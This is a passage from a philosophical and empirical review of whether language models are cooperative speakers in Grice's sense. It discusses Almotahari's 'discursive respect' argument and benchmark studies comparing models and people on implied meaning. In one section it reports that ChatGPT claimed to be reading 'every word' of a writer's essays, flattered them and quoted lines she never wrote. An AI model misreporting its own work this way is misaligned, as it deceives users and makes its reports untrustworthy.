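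A listener who took "red" literally and did not think about the speaker would answer 1/2, but no finite value of alpha produces that answer. The formula approaches 1/2 only as alpha falls towards minus infinity, which describes a speaker who tries to be uninformative. So alpha measures how rational a listener thinks speakers are only if the listener reasons about speakers. To test whether a language model does that, researchers have to compare the RSA model with alternatives, including the literal listener on its own, and see which best predicts the language model's answers.

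## The argument that cooperation needs an attitude models lack

Gvoždiak doubts that Grice's theory fits language models. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, accepts the theory and uses it to argue that models are not cooperative speakers. He would conclude this even if a model followed the maxims in every answer, because he thinks cooperation requires an attitude towards the other person that following the maxims doesn't guarantee. His numbered premises are roughly as follows.

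1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the other person.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful human assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way takes the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models cannot assert anything.

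"Assert" here means giving one's word that something is so, as part of a shared attempt to find something out. Almotahari admits that this narrow definition is partly a choice of terminology. In the everyday sense, any declarative remark is an assertion, and small children make many.

### Respect for the other person's goal

Almotahari takes his notion of respect from the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall, who described it in 1977 as a disposition to give some feature of a thing its proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. Such respect need not be moral; a boxer respects an opponent's left hook because ignoring it would be dangerous. Respect differs from esteem, since someone with no interest in stamps can admire a collector's knowledge without acting differently because of it. A speaker shows discursive respect by giving proper weight to what the other person wants from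 the conversation. In Grice's roadside example, B has it if A's need for petrol guides what B mentions.

Premise 1 then follows fairly directly from Grice. Speakers who try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear for a listener's sake are giving weight to the listener's goal. Almotahari adds that accidental conformity to the maxims would not count as cooperation. It could stop at any moment, so it couldn't explain why people cooperate so regularly in conversation. It also wouldn't be rational, because people can't be rational by accident.

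In Reto Gubelmann's example of such an accident, a tortoise crossing a beach happens to scratch the solution to a passer-by's problem into the sand. The tortoise hasn't told the passer-by anything. Almotahari's point about luck applies to the tortoise but not to a trained model, because developers reward helpful answers in post-training and the resulting tendency is stable enough for people to plan around. The point therefore doesn't rule out cooperation by models, and premise 2 needs an argument of its own.

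### What we would owe a model that respected us

Almotahari examines what discursive respect does between people rather than asking directly whether a model deliberates or cares. Either side could win a dispute over that question by picking a convenient sense of the words, since people already say that the thermostat thinks the room is cold and that the printer is cooperating today. Among other things, discursive respect within a joint undertaking creates an obligation to return it. If two people are doing something that succeeds only when both cooperate, and only one of them takes the other's goals into account, the one who doesn't is free riding, or "mooching".

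He illustrates this with a stranger who looks lost at a railway station. Someone asks whether the stranger needs help, but when the stranger begins to explain, the questioner says they were only curious and walks off. Offering help created an obligation that the questioner then ignored. Similarly, anyone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering doesn't owe the chatbot either one.

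The argument for premise 2 is that if a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. They don't owe it that respect, so the model has none for them. Some people feel that they ought to be polite to chatbots, and Almotahari compares them with players who dislike hurting a virtual dog in a video game. The players know that the dog isn't real, but the pretence still affects their feelings.

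This is the weakest step in his case. Darwall's definition has two parts, weighing something and acting on the result, and neither requires the ability to suffer. Yet Almotahari tentatively appeals to suffering to explain why we owe models nothing. Disrespect in conversation can make a person feel small, and a present-day model can't be harmed in that way. We may therefore owe the model nothing because it doesn't weigh our goals, or because nothing we do can hurt it, even if it weighs them well. Our freedom to close the tab is consistent with either explanation.

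Almotahari could close the gap in his argument by making vulnerability part of the attitude. He nearly does this when he says that if models became vulnerable in the relevant way, his reasoning would support the claim that they can cooperate in Grice's sense. But if engineers gave a model the capacity to feel slighted without changing how it chose its words, it would be odd if that made an uncooperative speaker cooperative. A's inference about the garage depends on how B decides what to mention, and it would work just as well if no snub could hurt B.

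The principle of reciprocity is open to question too. Almotahari supports it partly by quoting Grice, who was attracted to the idea that conversation resembles a contract but dropped it in favour of an appeal to each speaker's own interests. Almotahari also allows exceptions, such as a parent who takes a toddler's goals into account without expecting the same back, because most of the work naturally falls to the carer. He replies that such exchanges aren't Gricean conversations. The example of the tab is not clear-cut either. He grants for the sake of argument that models have conversational goals, and if a model's goal is to give users what they came for, a user who leaves after reading enough hasn't disregarded it.

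Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn reach a similar verdict in *AI assertion*, but they don't infer a missing attitude from a missing obligation. They hold that a speaker can assert only if listeners can sanction it for speaking badly. For this to be possible, listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They think some chatbots may meet the first two conditions but see little reason to think that any meets the third. To show why the third matters, they imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but nobody would call its readings assertions. Their argument and Almotahari's both depend on whether anything can be bad for a model. Butlin and Viebahn's is more direct, but it leaves open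 why a speaker must have something to lose, since a reliable speaker without interests would serve the listener equally well.

### The airport loudspeaker

A defender of models can grant that models have no beliefs or intentions, and that only creatures with beliefs and intentions make assertions, yet still resist premise 5. Models' outputs might still give people knowledge in essentially the way assertions do. Almotahari calls this "quasi-assertion", a term also used in Freiman and Miller's *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020). Freiman and Miller ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it over the loudspeaker but not when a computer does. The announcement has the same function and sounds the same in both cases, and passengers learn the gate number from it in the same way.

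They count a machine's output as a quasi-assertion if its makers designed it to come across much as human testimony does, and if it conforms to a standard of accuracy like the one that would apply to a person in that setting. One difference they list between people and machines is that only the human speaker has moral worth, so they agree with Almotahari about the moral facts. They dispute whether those facts affect how a listener comes to know something.

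Almotahari answers with a dilemma. If quasi-assertion needs cooperation in order to pass on knowledge, models can't do it, for the reasons he has given. If it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge, closer to an animal's alarm call or a reliable clock. Crediting models with "quasi-respect", a state that functions like respect but lacks the human associations, doesn't avoid the dilemma. One function of respect is to oblige the other party to return it, so a state with all the same functions would create that obligation too, and we have no such obligation to present-day models.

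Almotahari is vulnerable on the second half of the dilemma. He says that the employee's announcement differs from the computer's unless the employee is performing a mindless task robotically, but many airport announcements are presumably made that way. Freiman and Miller quote the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated announcements "fake testimony" yet grants that discovering the voice is automatic doesn't undermine a passenger's reason to believe it. Almotahari concedes that people may often learn things from speakers who don't care about them, if they have other evidence that the speaker is reliable. His claim is about how assertion works when everything goes as it should. That protects premise 5 but limits what the argument shows, because a model could then routinely tell people what they need to know and fall short only of an ideal that many human speakers also miss.

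Someone's good faith may still matter, but it could be the airline's rather than the machine's. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue that what a machine "asserts" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it. An airline accepts responsibility for its gate numbers, but it is much less clear who does so for a chatbot's answer about a rash.

### Speakers as organisms

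Gubelmann argued in 2024 that models cannot perform speech acts (things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising or warning) because they have no intentions and so cannot act at all. As a test, he imagines asking ChatGPT how to hunt deer and getting useless advice. In his view, we could credit it with an intention only if it made sense to ask whether it had malfunctioned or had misled us on purpose to protect the deer. The purpose would also have to be its own, not a safeguard its developers had added.

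This rests on a distinction Gubelmann takes from Kant, between mechanisms and organisms. A mechanism, such as a watch, gets its purpose entirely from its maker. Even a single-celled organism maintains itself, and in that minimal sense it has a goal that nobody gave it. Gubelmann classes models as mechanisms but has reservations, because they develop their own internal organisation in training and adapt to new tasks, which a mechanism in Kant's sense shouldn't be able to do. He suggests that they may be a first small step towards non-biological organisms.

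The argument's doubtful premise is that a goal given from outside cannot be the speaker's own. Gubelmann mentions soldiers under orders, who bear less responsibility for what they do. But a soldier who is ordered to report on a bridge and reports that it is clear has certainly asserted something.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues instead that models cannot learn causal relations, that understanding other minds means knowing what causes what in them, and that a system without this understanding can't perform speech acts. The first premise is empirical, and better models could refute it. Almotahari's argument is less vulnerable to such progress because Almotahari grants that models may have all sorts of beliefs and know a great deal about the world.

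### The case that models assert

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite extreme. They start from what they regard as simple observations, such as that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers correctly. They reason from there through a chain of ordinary connections: whatever answers questions performs speech acts, speech acts are actions, actions come from intentions, and reliable correct answers are a sign of knowledge and so of belief. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, able to assert, ask, plan and want things.

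They insist that they are arguing from evidence and are not functionalists, who hold that having a mind consists in being organised to work in a certain way. Finding Jones over a corpse with a knife in his hand is good evidence that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, they think a system that answers questions might conceivably have no mind, but that this possibility is no reason to doubt that ChatGPT has one. They also set out to rebut the objection that nothing can be better or worse for a model, so they would also reject Almotahari's account of why we owe it nothing.

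Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on their first observation. They defend it by saying that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, with an accuracy, if pressed for a figure, of well over 99%. But people built up that record by judging things like neighbours, dogs and refrigerators, in a world where nearly everything that talked fluently was a person. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we detect people and merely infer minds, and they reply that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This shows that we can disregard bodies when we attribute minds, but not that we can disregard fluent language, which is the cue in question.

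One of Cappelen and Dever's own examples shows the danger. They list as an observation that ChatGPT, asked to edit a piece of writing, will read it over and suggest improvements. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes what happened in 2025 when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised each piece, assured her that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines that she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. Cappelen and Dever warn against treating poor performance as proof that there is no mind, and people bluff about their reading too. But the problem here is the observation itself, because for several exchanges ChatGPT appeared to be reading when it was not.

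Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position. They see real grounds for saying that chatbots assert. After suitable training, part of a chatbot's function is to be informative. Chatbots also switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending, and they defend and explain what they have stated, and take it back when someone shows that it is wrong. Williams and Bayne weigh these grounds against doubts about whether chatbots understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, grasp what others think, and are accountable to the norms of assertion.

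Williams and Bayne answer that all of these come in degrees. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today isn't quite asserting that she went to the zoo, and they call this proto-assertion. They think chatbots are also partway to assertion, though with a different mix of strengths. As evidence of belief, they cite an experiment on two LLaMA models in which researchers found a pattern of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along that pattern, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The evidence they cite on reasoning about other minds is weaker, and they describe that ability as brittle at best.

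The graded view fits the evidence well, but it depends on the assumption that partial capacities amount to partial assertion. Critics say that asserting, like promising, is something one either does or doesn't do. The label "proto-assertion" is also not very informative about any particular system until someone specifies which capacities the system has and how strongly.

Part of this disagreement is about what "assert" means. Almotahari would say that the toddler asserts in the everyday sense but not in his, and he could say the same of a chatbot without contradicting Williams and Bayne. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, therefore doesn't defend a single definition and argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. Once the definition is settled, the remaining question is whether a model's answers depend in the right way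 on what the listener is trying to find out.

### Does a model know what it is for a sentence to be true?

Almotahari's final doubt draws on an idea about chess from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone could learn to sort final positions into wins for White, wins for Black and draws, but they wouldn't understand winning if they had no idea that players try to win. Similarly, understanding what it is for an English sentence to be true takes more than sorting sentences into true and false; it also takes knowing how to use that distinction to govern what one asserts. Almotahari argues that governing assertions in this way is the same as getting things right for the listener, which takes discursive respect. If models are incapable of that respect, they don't grasp truth in English, and Almotahari doubts that they could then know what an English sentence means.

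He anticipates the objection that an inability need not be a lack of knowledge, since a violinist with an injured hand can't play the Kreutzer Sonata but still knows how. He replies that the violinist only needs an obstacle removed, whereas a model would need something added, namely the kind of vulnerability that makes respect due.

This is less convincing than the rest, and he offers it as a challenge for others to meet, without claiming that it is unanswerable. He himself says that a bullshitter understands perfectly well how truth ought to govern assertion but doesn't care. So someone can understand the role of truth without caring about the listener. He can reply that the bullshitter is at least capable of respect, but then he has to explain why knowing what "true" means should require a capacity to be hurt.

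Someone can doubt what a model knows and still accept that its words have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), whose argument from intentions was discussed earlier, go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* and deny that the sentences have even literal meaning. Stone and Stojnić reply that meaning requires little, and that a chatbot's sentences have it without any mind behind them. Critics who say that ChatGPT invented quotations from Guinzburg's essays are taking its sentences to have their ordinary meaning, since otherwise the sentences could not be false.

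### What a perfect score would show

Premises 1 to 6 don't undermine a model's score on items like the one about Barb, where the model only interprets other people's talk. The doubt about truth is the only part of the argument that would undermine those scores.

Suppose a model being tested as a speaker answers every question with the right amount of accurate, relevant and clear information. On Almotahari's view, its perfect score shows that its answers conform to the maxims, but not that the model is cooperating. A harder test wouldn't help, because the attitude he thinks the model lacks would not appear in its answers.

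On a functional view, cooperation is a reliable tendency to weigh the listener's goal and speak accordingly, so a test score can be evidence of it. The evidence is stronger if the test varies the goal while keeping the question the same. For example, a traveller may ask whether the last train has gone because they hope to catch it, while a guest at a hotel beside the line may ask because they hope to sleep. A speaker who weighs their goals would tell the traveller about the night bus and the guest about the freight train due at two. A model that has only learned what usually follows a question about trains would tend to give both the same reply.

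A good test would also include cases where helping the listener means disappointing them. Guinzburg needed to hear that ChatGPT hadn't opened her essays, but it sent her compliments instead. On the functional view, that answer counts against the model, and a long record of telling users unwelcome truths would count in its favour. Almotahari also treats fabricated answers as evidence that models lack respect, but no record of good answers would change his verdict as long as we could end a conversation with a model without owing it an apology.

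## The case for keeping tests built on human pragmatics

Suppose a pharmacy wants a model to answer customers' messages. One customer writes, "I'm nearly out, and I'm away from Friday." The pharmacy needs to know whether the model will treat this as a request for an early refill, and it can find out without settling Almotahari's question about respect. A pragmatic test is relevant because its answer key records what people take such remarks to mean. People write the messages and are affected by the replies, so the model should match their reading, however it arrives at it.

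Comparing a model's answers with a human answer key can also reveal faults that users would mind. In *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the reading "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." We can count this as a mistake without a theory of how the model works.

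This defence is incomplete, because the next customer's message won't be in any test. The pharmacy has to assume that a model that understood the test items will also understand new remarks, and Gvoždiak disputes that inference. So a defender of the tests needs some reason to think that models learn something general about how people talk.

### Can a model learn pragmatic norms from text?

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that it can. He starts from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two people live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their signals, then cuts the cable and pretends to be one of them. The other islander, who has only a couple of sticks, begs for help against a bear. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would be exposed, because it has never connected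 the word "stick" with a stick.

Gubelmann replies that most people couldn't give useful advice about bears either, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the language. The octopus could also have given good advice with more of the same input, for example if it had listened in on two more islanders who were experts at fending off bears with sticks and talked about nothing else.

This reply rests on a view of meaning that Gubelmann takes from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, that words have meaning because a community follows norms for using them, not because each word is matched with an object. He therefore claims that models can learn these norms from the traces the norms leave in text. Gubelmann is writing about meaning in general, but his argument extends naturally to implicature. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic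 language understanding in humans and language models*, point out that a story in which someone says "It's cold in here" may then mention that somebody closed the window. A model could learn from this what the remark was for. They add that texts seldom explain why someone told a white lie or spoke ironically, so a model would have to rely on indirect clues, such as a description of how the characters felt.

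Gubelmann also holds that models can't perform speech acts. The two views are compatible, since a system could learn how people use promises without being able to make one. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to his account, arguing that people use models within their linguistic practices but that models don't take part in them, because that requires experience and accountability. A defender of the tests can accept this, because working out that Barb isn't coming to the party doesn't require being accountable to her.

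Gubelmann expects no principled limit on models' linguistic performance, but that does not establish which norms a given model has learned or how much text it needed to learn them.

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. It tested small models trained on fewer than 10 million or 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), limits meant to imitate the conditions in which children learn language. The test is based on one for children, in which a puppet asks a question, two other puppets answer, and the child points out the silly answer. Asked "How do you prefer your tea?", for example, one puppet answers "With milk" and the other "In a cup". Askari and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand the 25 original conversations to 2,250 and checked the results by hand. A model passed an item if it gave the sensible answer a higher probability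 than the silly one, after a correction for length, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the answer should do | Average of four models, under 10 million tokens | Average of four models, under 100 million tokens | OLMo-1B, 3 trillion tokens | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say enough | 48% | 58% | 76% | 58% |
| Not say too much | 47% | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Be truthful | 69% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
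| Be relevant | 61% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Be polite | 63% | 64% | 67% | 93% |

In every row, scores rise with the amount of text, as we would expect from Gubelmann's account. The small models are worst at judging how much to say. Askari and colleagues suggest that the right amount depends on the question, whereas a model can learn a lot about truth from plain statements of fact.

The comparison with children is weak. Only eight children took part, with an average age of six to seven, and they heard five conversations for each maxim. They had to identify the silly answer, while the models only had to assign it a lower probability. Frequency could also explain some of the models' successes. "I live on the moon" is an improbable answer to "Where do you live?", and a model could rank it low without having learned any norm of truthfulness.

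### Performance and competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that a model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested. Critics of the tests usually worry about models that pass without it. The paper relies on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence, which is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam can perform well without being competent, and one who knows the subject can panic and perform badly. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who test models are quick to suspect success without competence but rarely consider that a competent model may have performed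 badly.

They call this an anthropocentric bias and describe two forms of it. One form, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something incidental to the ability may have caused it. For example, an earlier study had found that people were better than models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

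Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before answering. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks into mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

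In a third kind of case, a network has learned a general method but something else it has learned interferes. Researchers have seen this in small networks that learn a form of clock arithmetic, where memorised answers keep interfering for a while after the network has learned a method that works for every sum. This may also be why models in the studies described earlier could solve a type of puzzle but got the altered version of a famous one wrong.

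Mechanistic chauvinism, the other form of the bias, is the assumption that a model which matches people by some non-human method isn't really competent. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A system that looks up answers in a huge table of memorised sums can't add, because it will fail on any sum that isn't in the table, but a network with a general method can, even if no person has ever added that way. They think competence should be judged by how general and flexible the method is, whether or not it resembles ours.

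Applied to implicature, this is a good reply to part of Gvoždiak's argument. If Millière and Rathkopf are right, a model can work on different assumptions from people without disqualifying its score, unless those assumptions make it fail on new remarks.

But by the same standard, anyone defending the model's competence has to show that its method is general. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that models match or surpass people on several linguistic tasks while processing language in strikingly different ways, and that high scores can fall quickly when the test material differs from what the model was prepared for. Millière and Rathkopf would not object to the different processing, but the falling scores would count against competence by their own criterion.

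Millière and Rathkopf's argument also creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep both the test and Grice's explanation. For Grice, grasping an implicature means recognising what the speaker intends. A system with a general method that never represents a speaker would therefore not be doing what Grice described, even if it always gave the right reading. Millière and Rathkopf would treat the human ability as a starting point for research and let the definition change as researchers learn how models work. That is reasonable, but then a high score means only that the model reliably recovers what speakers imply, not that it understands speakers in Grice's sense.

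### Was the comparison with people fair?

The case of the nested clauses shows that the human side of a comparison needs as much care as the model's side. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, about a 2024 study by Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, which reported that models lagged well behind people at understanding simple English. A typical item told the reader that Cleo kissed Alice, that Alice was kissed by Mary, and that Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary. It then asked, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer was no. People in the original study scored about 90%.

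Goldberg and colleagues suspected that people had managed this by looking back at the statements. They gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and the question on one page and scored 85.2%. The others saw the question only after the statement had disappeared and scored 73.0%. GPT-4 had scored 81%, and OpenAI's newer o1 model got everything right.

They also found that the original study had marked models too harshly. Two people re-marked the models' free-text answers and judged a quarter of the original marks ungenerous or wrong. Llama-2-70B gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative on every item. The version published in the journal *Open Mind*, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), concludes that models' apparent deficits may come from the design of the task and from assumptions about how well people do.

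People who can't look back may not be the right comparison, though. A model still has the statement in its input when it processes the question, so the people with everything on one page were in a more similar position. They did slightly better than GPT-4 but worse than o1. Goldberg and colleagues answer that people mostly reread when they have failed to understand, so a score with rereading exaggerates how well they understood the first time. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions, and GPT-4 outscored only the people who couldn't look back.

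The test items are logic puzzles about who did what to whom, so the scores are weak evidence about implicature, but the errors are more relevant. In 40% of the items, the question was about an action that people usually return, such as a kiss or a hug. People made more mistakes on these items, and so did the weaker models. Someone who learns that Mary kissed Alice may well suppose that Alice kissed her back, but under the answer key this ordinary inference was an error.

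### The first comparisons on implied meaning

Hu and colleagues compared seven models with 374 people in 2022, using items that specialists had written about seven phenomena: white lies, indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims, metaphor, humour and whether two sentences belong together. Most of the wrong answer options represented a particular kind of mistake. In one item, a woman points at a full bag of rubbish as her husband is about to leave and asks, "Are you going out?" The options are that she wants him to take the rubbish out (correct), to tell her his plans (literal), to bring friends over, or to spend more time with the family.

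The smallest models did no better than chance. The largest did better than chance on nearly everything and came close to people on some tasks. The best was text-davinci-002, a predecessor of ChatGPT. When it got an item wrong, it tended to choose the literal reading over the unrelated ones, as people did, though it chose the literal reading more often than they did. For indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor, items that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the larger models.

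The models did worst on humour, irony and flouted maxims. text-davinci-002 picked the punchline that people preferred only 55% of the time. In one item on maxims, Leslie saw Jane with a man last night and asks her who he was. Jane answers, "The latte is unbelievable here." She doesn't want to discuss it, but a reader can work this out only by expecting an answer and noticing that none came. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may not have represented social expectations of this kind. If they are right, a test based on Grice revealed an assumption that people make and those models lacked, which a critic would say such tests can't do.

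To see how readers used the story, the researchers ran two further experiments. In one, they removed the story and left only the remark and the question. People and models lost accuracy in a similar pattern, with the biggest loss on irony. In the other, they shuffled the words of the story, and the models still did reasonably well on most tasks other than metaphor. Hu and colleagues didn't try the shuffled stories on people, but they expected people to struggle. If people do struggle, the models were getting similar results from individual words that people would need to read in order.

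Laura Ruis and colleagues used a simpler test, which Hu and colleagues describe. The model reads a short exchange in which Esther asks Juan whether he can make it to her party, and he replies that he has to work. The tester then checks whether the model gives "which means no" a higher probability than "which means yes". Most kinds of model scored close to chance, but models tuned to follow individual instructions did much better. GPT-4 scored 82.3% after one worked example, compared with 86.2% for people.

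Millière and Rathkopf's distinction helps to separate two possible explanations for this effect of instruction tuning. Tuning might teach a model something about implied meaning, which would increase its competence. Or it might only teach the model to do what a tester asks, which would improve its performance by revealing what it had already learned from text. Tuning wasn't enough by itself, since two of the smallest models in Hu and colleagues' study were instruction-tuned and still scored at chance.

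### Later scores

In *Does GPT-4 surpass human performance in linguistic pragmatics?*, Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa (2023) wrote 20 short dialogues, most of which had a speaker breaking a maxim, and asked models and 147 people, "How do you interpret this dialogue?" They marked the answers themselves, from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 4.80 and the best person 4.55. A group of mostly Serbian students averaged 2.80 and a group of Americans 2.34. The paper appeared in a journal only in June 2025, as Language Log's *The linguistic pragmatics of LLMs* (2025) notes, but the models date from August 2023 or earlier.

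The low human scores don't show that most people understand conversation badly. For full marks, an answer had to identify the communicative problem that the broken maxim caused, which the question didn't ask for. A participant who got the joke and summarised the scene in one line could easily get a 3, whereas GPT-4 tends to explain at length. The native speakers also did worse than the Serbians, who were working in a second language. Bojić and colleagues put this down to education, age and motivation, among other things. These are auxiliary factors in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, except that here they lowered people's scores rather than a model's.

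In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) gave people and models the same 36 items and asked them only to choose between two readings. Twenty people scored 92.1%, GPT-4o-mini 86.1% and Gemini-flash-1.5 80.6%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few items a real difference could easily go undetected. People and models also struggled with different items. People had most trouble with roundabout descriptions of causes, such as "The intruders were the reason behind the passing of the victims". The models had most trouble with "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", which should suggest that she didn't paint it, though Kang admits that other readings are reasonable. Both models were small and already old when the paper came out.

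*Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a short paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, gives too little evidence for its claim that newer models are getting worse. One of its measures compares how often a reader calls a statement false when told to take it as people would normally mean it and when told to take it literally. The rate was lower under the literal instruction by about 7 points for people, 3 for GPT-3.5, 1.5 for GPT-4o, 1 for Claude Opus 4 and 0 for GPT-4.1. The paper concludes that GPT-3.5 was the most competent model. But on a second measure, which tests whether answers change when the implied contrast matters in the conversation, GPT-4.1's answers changed by 24.6 points and GPT-3.5's by only about 3. The paper's discussion also mistakenly attributes GPT-4.1's success on this measure to GPT-4o.

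Arai and Ren kept the question fixed and varied the situation, so that familiar phrases would be of little help. "Don't you feel cold?" means "please close the window" when a timid guest says it to a host sitting by an open window. The wrong options are what the question would mean in other situations. On the 400 hardest items, people averaged 88%, OpenAI's o3 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%.

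The gap arises partly because they kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, and then favoured those on which models and people differed. The paper's introduction also gives a different best score, 76% for GPT-4o. The kind of mistake is still informative. The models often chose a reading that was too strong for the situation, as in the sibling and shopping examples, whereas the models of 2022 had leaned towards literal readings.

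The most recent evidence comes from *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 47 models, including several from 2026. It measured how each model's answers changed when it reasoned more before answering, rather than ranking the models. In one example, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to decide whether the speaker believes that not all of them do. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning made literal readings of "some" or "or" more common. GPT-5 drew the inference from "some" 20.6 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. DeepSeek-V4 drew it more often with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too, but not when the question had a different format.

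With more reasoning, models generally did as well or better on inferences that depend on the situation. For example, Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers to questions.

Kou and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and made them answer at once. The models tended to favour "not all" early in their reasoning and abandoned it later, so a literal answer after long reasoning doesn't show that a model can't draw the inference. This fits the distinction between performance and competence, but it complicates the lesson of the glow sticks, because the extra reasoning moved the models away from the usual human reading. It is also a practical reason to keep the tests, since a developer who checked only mathematics and coding would see more reasoning as an improvement and miss the change in how the model reads ordinary speech.

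### What shared answers and shared errors can show

When a model and a person both conclude that Barb isn't coming to the party, they may have reached that answer in different ways. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models they tested either relied on surface cues or had acquired a rough ability to track what people think, because this helps to predict what people write. Their experiments couldn't show which explanation was right.

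If surface cues are enough for some items, people may be relying on them too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models on stories about what a character believes. People were more sensitive than the models to what the character knew. But wording also influenced people, such as whether the story says "John thinks" or only describes where John looks, and the size of this effect was well within the range for the models. The statistics of language could therefore explain the effect of wording in people, but not their main ability to track what someone knows.

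Shared errors seem to be better evidence of a common cause than shared correct answers, because there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. If two readers err for unrelated reasons on an item with three wrong options, and each picks one at random, they will agree a third of the time, so agreement well above that suggests a common cause. But the cause needn't be an assumption about the speaker. In Hu and colleagues' study, the shared error was the literal reading, which a reader reaches by understanding the words and failing to apply the cooperative principle. That error shows that the person and the model both understood the sentence, but it can't show that they share an assumption neither of them used on that item.

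The mistakes about Mary's kiss are more interesting because a reader makes them by going beyond the words in the way people usually do. But a model could make the same mistakes because texts about kissing often describe it as mutual. To find out whether a model shares an assumption with people, researchers have to change that assumption and see whether the model's answers and people's answers change together. For instance, they could add that the person who says "some boys play" has seen only half of the boys. A reader who had assumed the speaker was well informed should then stop inferring that the others don't play, while a reader who had only learned that "some" goes with "not all" would have no reason to stop.

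## The argument that human tests must be validated afresh for models

Nobody can observe a person's grasp of implied meaning directly, so testers have to infer it from answers. Psychologists call an attribute of this kind a construct, and intelligence and anxiety are other examples. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports the claim that the test has measured a particular ability. It is a property of the claim rather than the test. A good score on items like the one about Barb and the party might support the claim that a pupil can follow hints in English, but not that the pupil would make a good diplomat or that a model with the same score can follow hints.

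Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, an article for the 2027 volume of the *Annual Review of Psychology*, sets out the five kinds of evidence that psychologists use to support such claims. Applied to a test made of items like Barb's, they come to this:

| Kind of evidence | What a tester would check |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover implied meaning in general, or only refused invitations |
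| Response processes | Whether respondents reach the answer by connecting Barb's reply with Alan's question |
| Internal structure | Whether respondents who do well on one item tend to do well on others that need the same ability |
| Relations to other variables | Whether scores go with related abilities, and with catching hints outside the test |
| Consequences | What happens when somebody acts on the scores, for example by letting a model answer a pharmacy's messages |

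Lin also cites a stricter definition by Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists in the test taker and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. If a model picks "she is not going" only because "I have to work" often goes with a refusal, its answer would stay the same even if its grasp of implied meaning changed. The item therefore fails the second condition for that model, even though the answer is right.

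### One score, two populations

Measurement invariance, the sameness of measurement across groups that Gvoždiak's argument puts in doubt, has an exact definition. In a simple statistical model, a respondent's score $X_i$ on item $i$ is

$$X_i = b_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

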